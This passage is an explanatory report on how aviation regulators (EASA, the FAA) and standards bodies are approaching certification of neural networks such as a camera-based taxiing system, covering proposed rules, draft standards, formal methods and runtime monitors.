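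EASA has relied mainly on concept papers, which guide applicants but are not law. According to its AI roadmap, the agency already applies them to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular project.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07. EASA wrote them in response to the European Union's AI Act and aims to maintain the present level of safety. They set general standards for Level 1 and Level 2 AI. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Organisations would also have to monitor performance in service and introduce any retrained network through a documented change process.

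The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Taken literally, this would exclude a network like TaxiNet however well it performed in tests, because nobody can fully explain how it turns pixels into an estimate.

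Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that responses to the comments were still pending. A second proposal would apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. The rulemaking task also covers airports.

EASA published a draft third issue of its concept paper (EASA, 2026) on 3 June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also adds Level 3 systems, which may operate with the human user far away or absent. An aircraft that taxis without a pilot therefore falls under the draft guidance, and the rules proposed in November do not cover it.

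### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, as summarised by Bezzecchi and colleagues, recommends using existing methods wherever they work and starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes during operation, and the first approvals will be for learned AI.

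When existing methods do not fit, the applicant and the FAA agree on suitable evidence in an "issue paper". Collins Aerospace obtained one for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company described the network's operational design domain (ODD), training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough. The function is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

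This is a precedent, but a much easier case than TaxiNet. The network replaces an algorithm that needs more computation, so engineers can check its answers against the algorithm's. No such algorithm gives the correct CTE for every possible picture of a runway. The agreement also concerns the kind of evidence required, not approval of a finished product.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which it expects measurable requirements. Most of them correspond to methods that researchers have tried on taxiing networks.

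| FAA characteristic | Possible evidence for a taxiing network |
|---|---|
| Precision | how closely the estimates match the labels in the data |
| Behaviour | what it outputs inside and outside the ODD |
| Expected error | the likely CTE error in use |
| Level of confidence | a statistical confidence level for its outputs |
| Sensitivity | how far the estimate moves when pixels change |
| Data completeness | pictures that cover all valid inputs |

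Data completeness would be the weak point, because nobody can list every valid picture of a runway.

### A joint standard that is still a draft

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a common standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It is meant to do for neural networks what DO-178C does for conventional software. The standard adds a stage that covers data, training and checks on the trained model. After that stage, the existing standards apply to putting the model on the aircraft.

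EUROCAE invited comments on a draft of ED-324 until mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, although EUROCAE's *WG-114* page had given a target of 31 December 2026. Neither body seems to have announced publication by early October 2026.

The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. Both regulators take part in the work, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that each has reservations. EASA worries that the standard will come too late for its own rules. The FAA objects that the draft focuses on how developers build a network and includes too little on testing the finished one.

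The FAA's objection matters for taxiing research, most of which examines finished networks. A careful development process would make it more likely that someone collected pictures with afternoon shadows, but only tests or proofs on the trained network can show whether it handles them. A proof gives little evidence that the operational design domain (ODD) was sensible, so a regulator would need evidence about both the development process and the trained network.

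### What a proof can count towards

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already allows mathematical proofs to replace some tests and reviews of conventional software. In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a study of whether proofs could play a similar role for neural networks.

According to Cofer, the study matched formal methods to EASA's learning assurance objectives and tried them on a network that estimates the remaining life of a piece of equipment. The team checked stability, robustness and monotonicity. Stability means small changes near the training data do not cause large changes in the output, while robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD). Monotonicity means the output moves in only one direction as an input rises, so more wear, for example, never lengthens the predicted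 life. The team used statistics rather than proofs to check data quality.

An equivalent requirement for TaxiNet would be that the estimated cross-track error always grows as the aircraft moves away from the line, but no single input represents that movement, so the proof would again depend on an image model.

Collins Aerospace hoped the study would lead EASA to accept formal methods for some of its objectives. Two years later, Bezzecchi and colleagues still described EASA as exploring them. Cofer suggests two ways to begin. At level D, developers could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. At higher levels, up to A, he would allow only networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, for which a proof or very dense testing can rule out unintended behaviour. He excludes networks with image inputs from these higher levels. His proposal to go up to level A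 is more permissive than EASA's current position.

### Credit for a monitor and a backup

Runtime assurance could reduce the evidence needed for the network. Suppose leaving the runway counts as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testing a network alone against that limit would take about 30 million hours without a failure. If the network endangers the aircraft once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail in one of every 10,000 such cases, the combined rate is also 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testing would then take about 3,000 hours for the network and 30,000 trials for the monitor and backup, provided they do not fail for the same reasons.

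It is unclear whether regulators will accept this argument for a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower a network's assurance level just because it is part of a larger system, and that the FAA did not do so for the cruising-altitude network. These positions do not settle what either agency would do if an independent monitor could override the network. EASA is studying runtime monitors as a possible form of evidence. Cofer includes the ASTM F3269 design among his recommended tools, but his recommendation is a manufacturer's proposal. Neither agency appears to have said publicly that following F3269 is enough to get a network approved.

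### What is flying

In 2020, Airbus completed ATTOL, a research project in which an A350-1000 airliner taxied, took off and landed automatically using image recognition. The flights were tests and did not amount to approval for airline service. That year, the FAA approved Garmin's Autoland, which can land a small aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated. Autoland navigates by GPS instead of recognising the runway with a camera, so its approval sets no precedent for a perception network.

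No approved system appears to use a neural network to steer an aircraft on the ground or guide its landing. In July 2026, *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military and Aerospace Electronics, reported that AI had not yet moved beyond decision support. Bezzecchi and colleagues had expected EASA to formally approve the first AI applications by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 paper mentions no approved product.

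Progress towards automatic steering may be slow. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 before 2035. His account is second-hand, and EASA has already decided to propose rules for Level 2, which suggests that it wants to be ready sooner.
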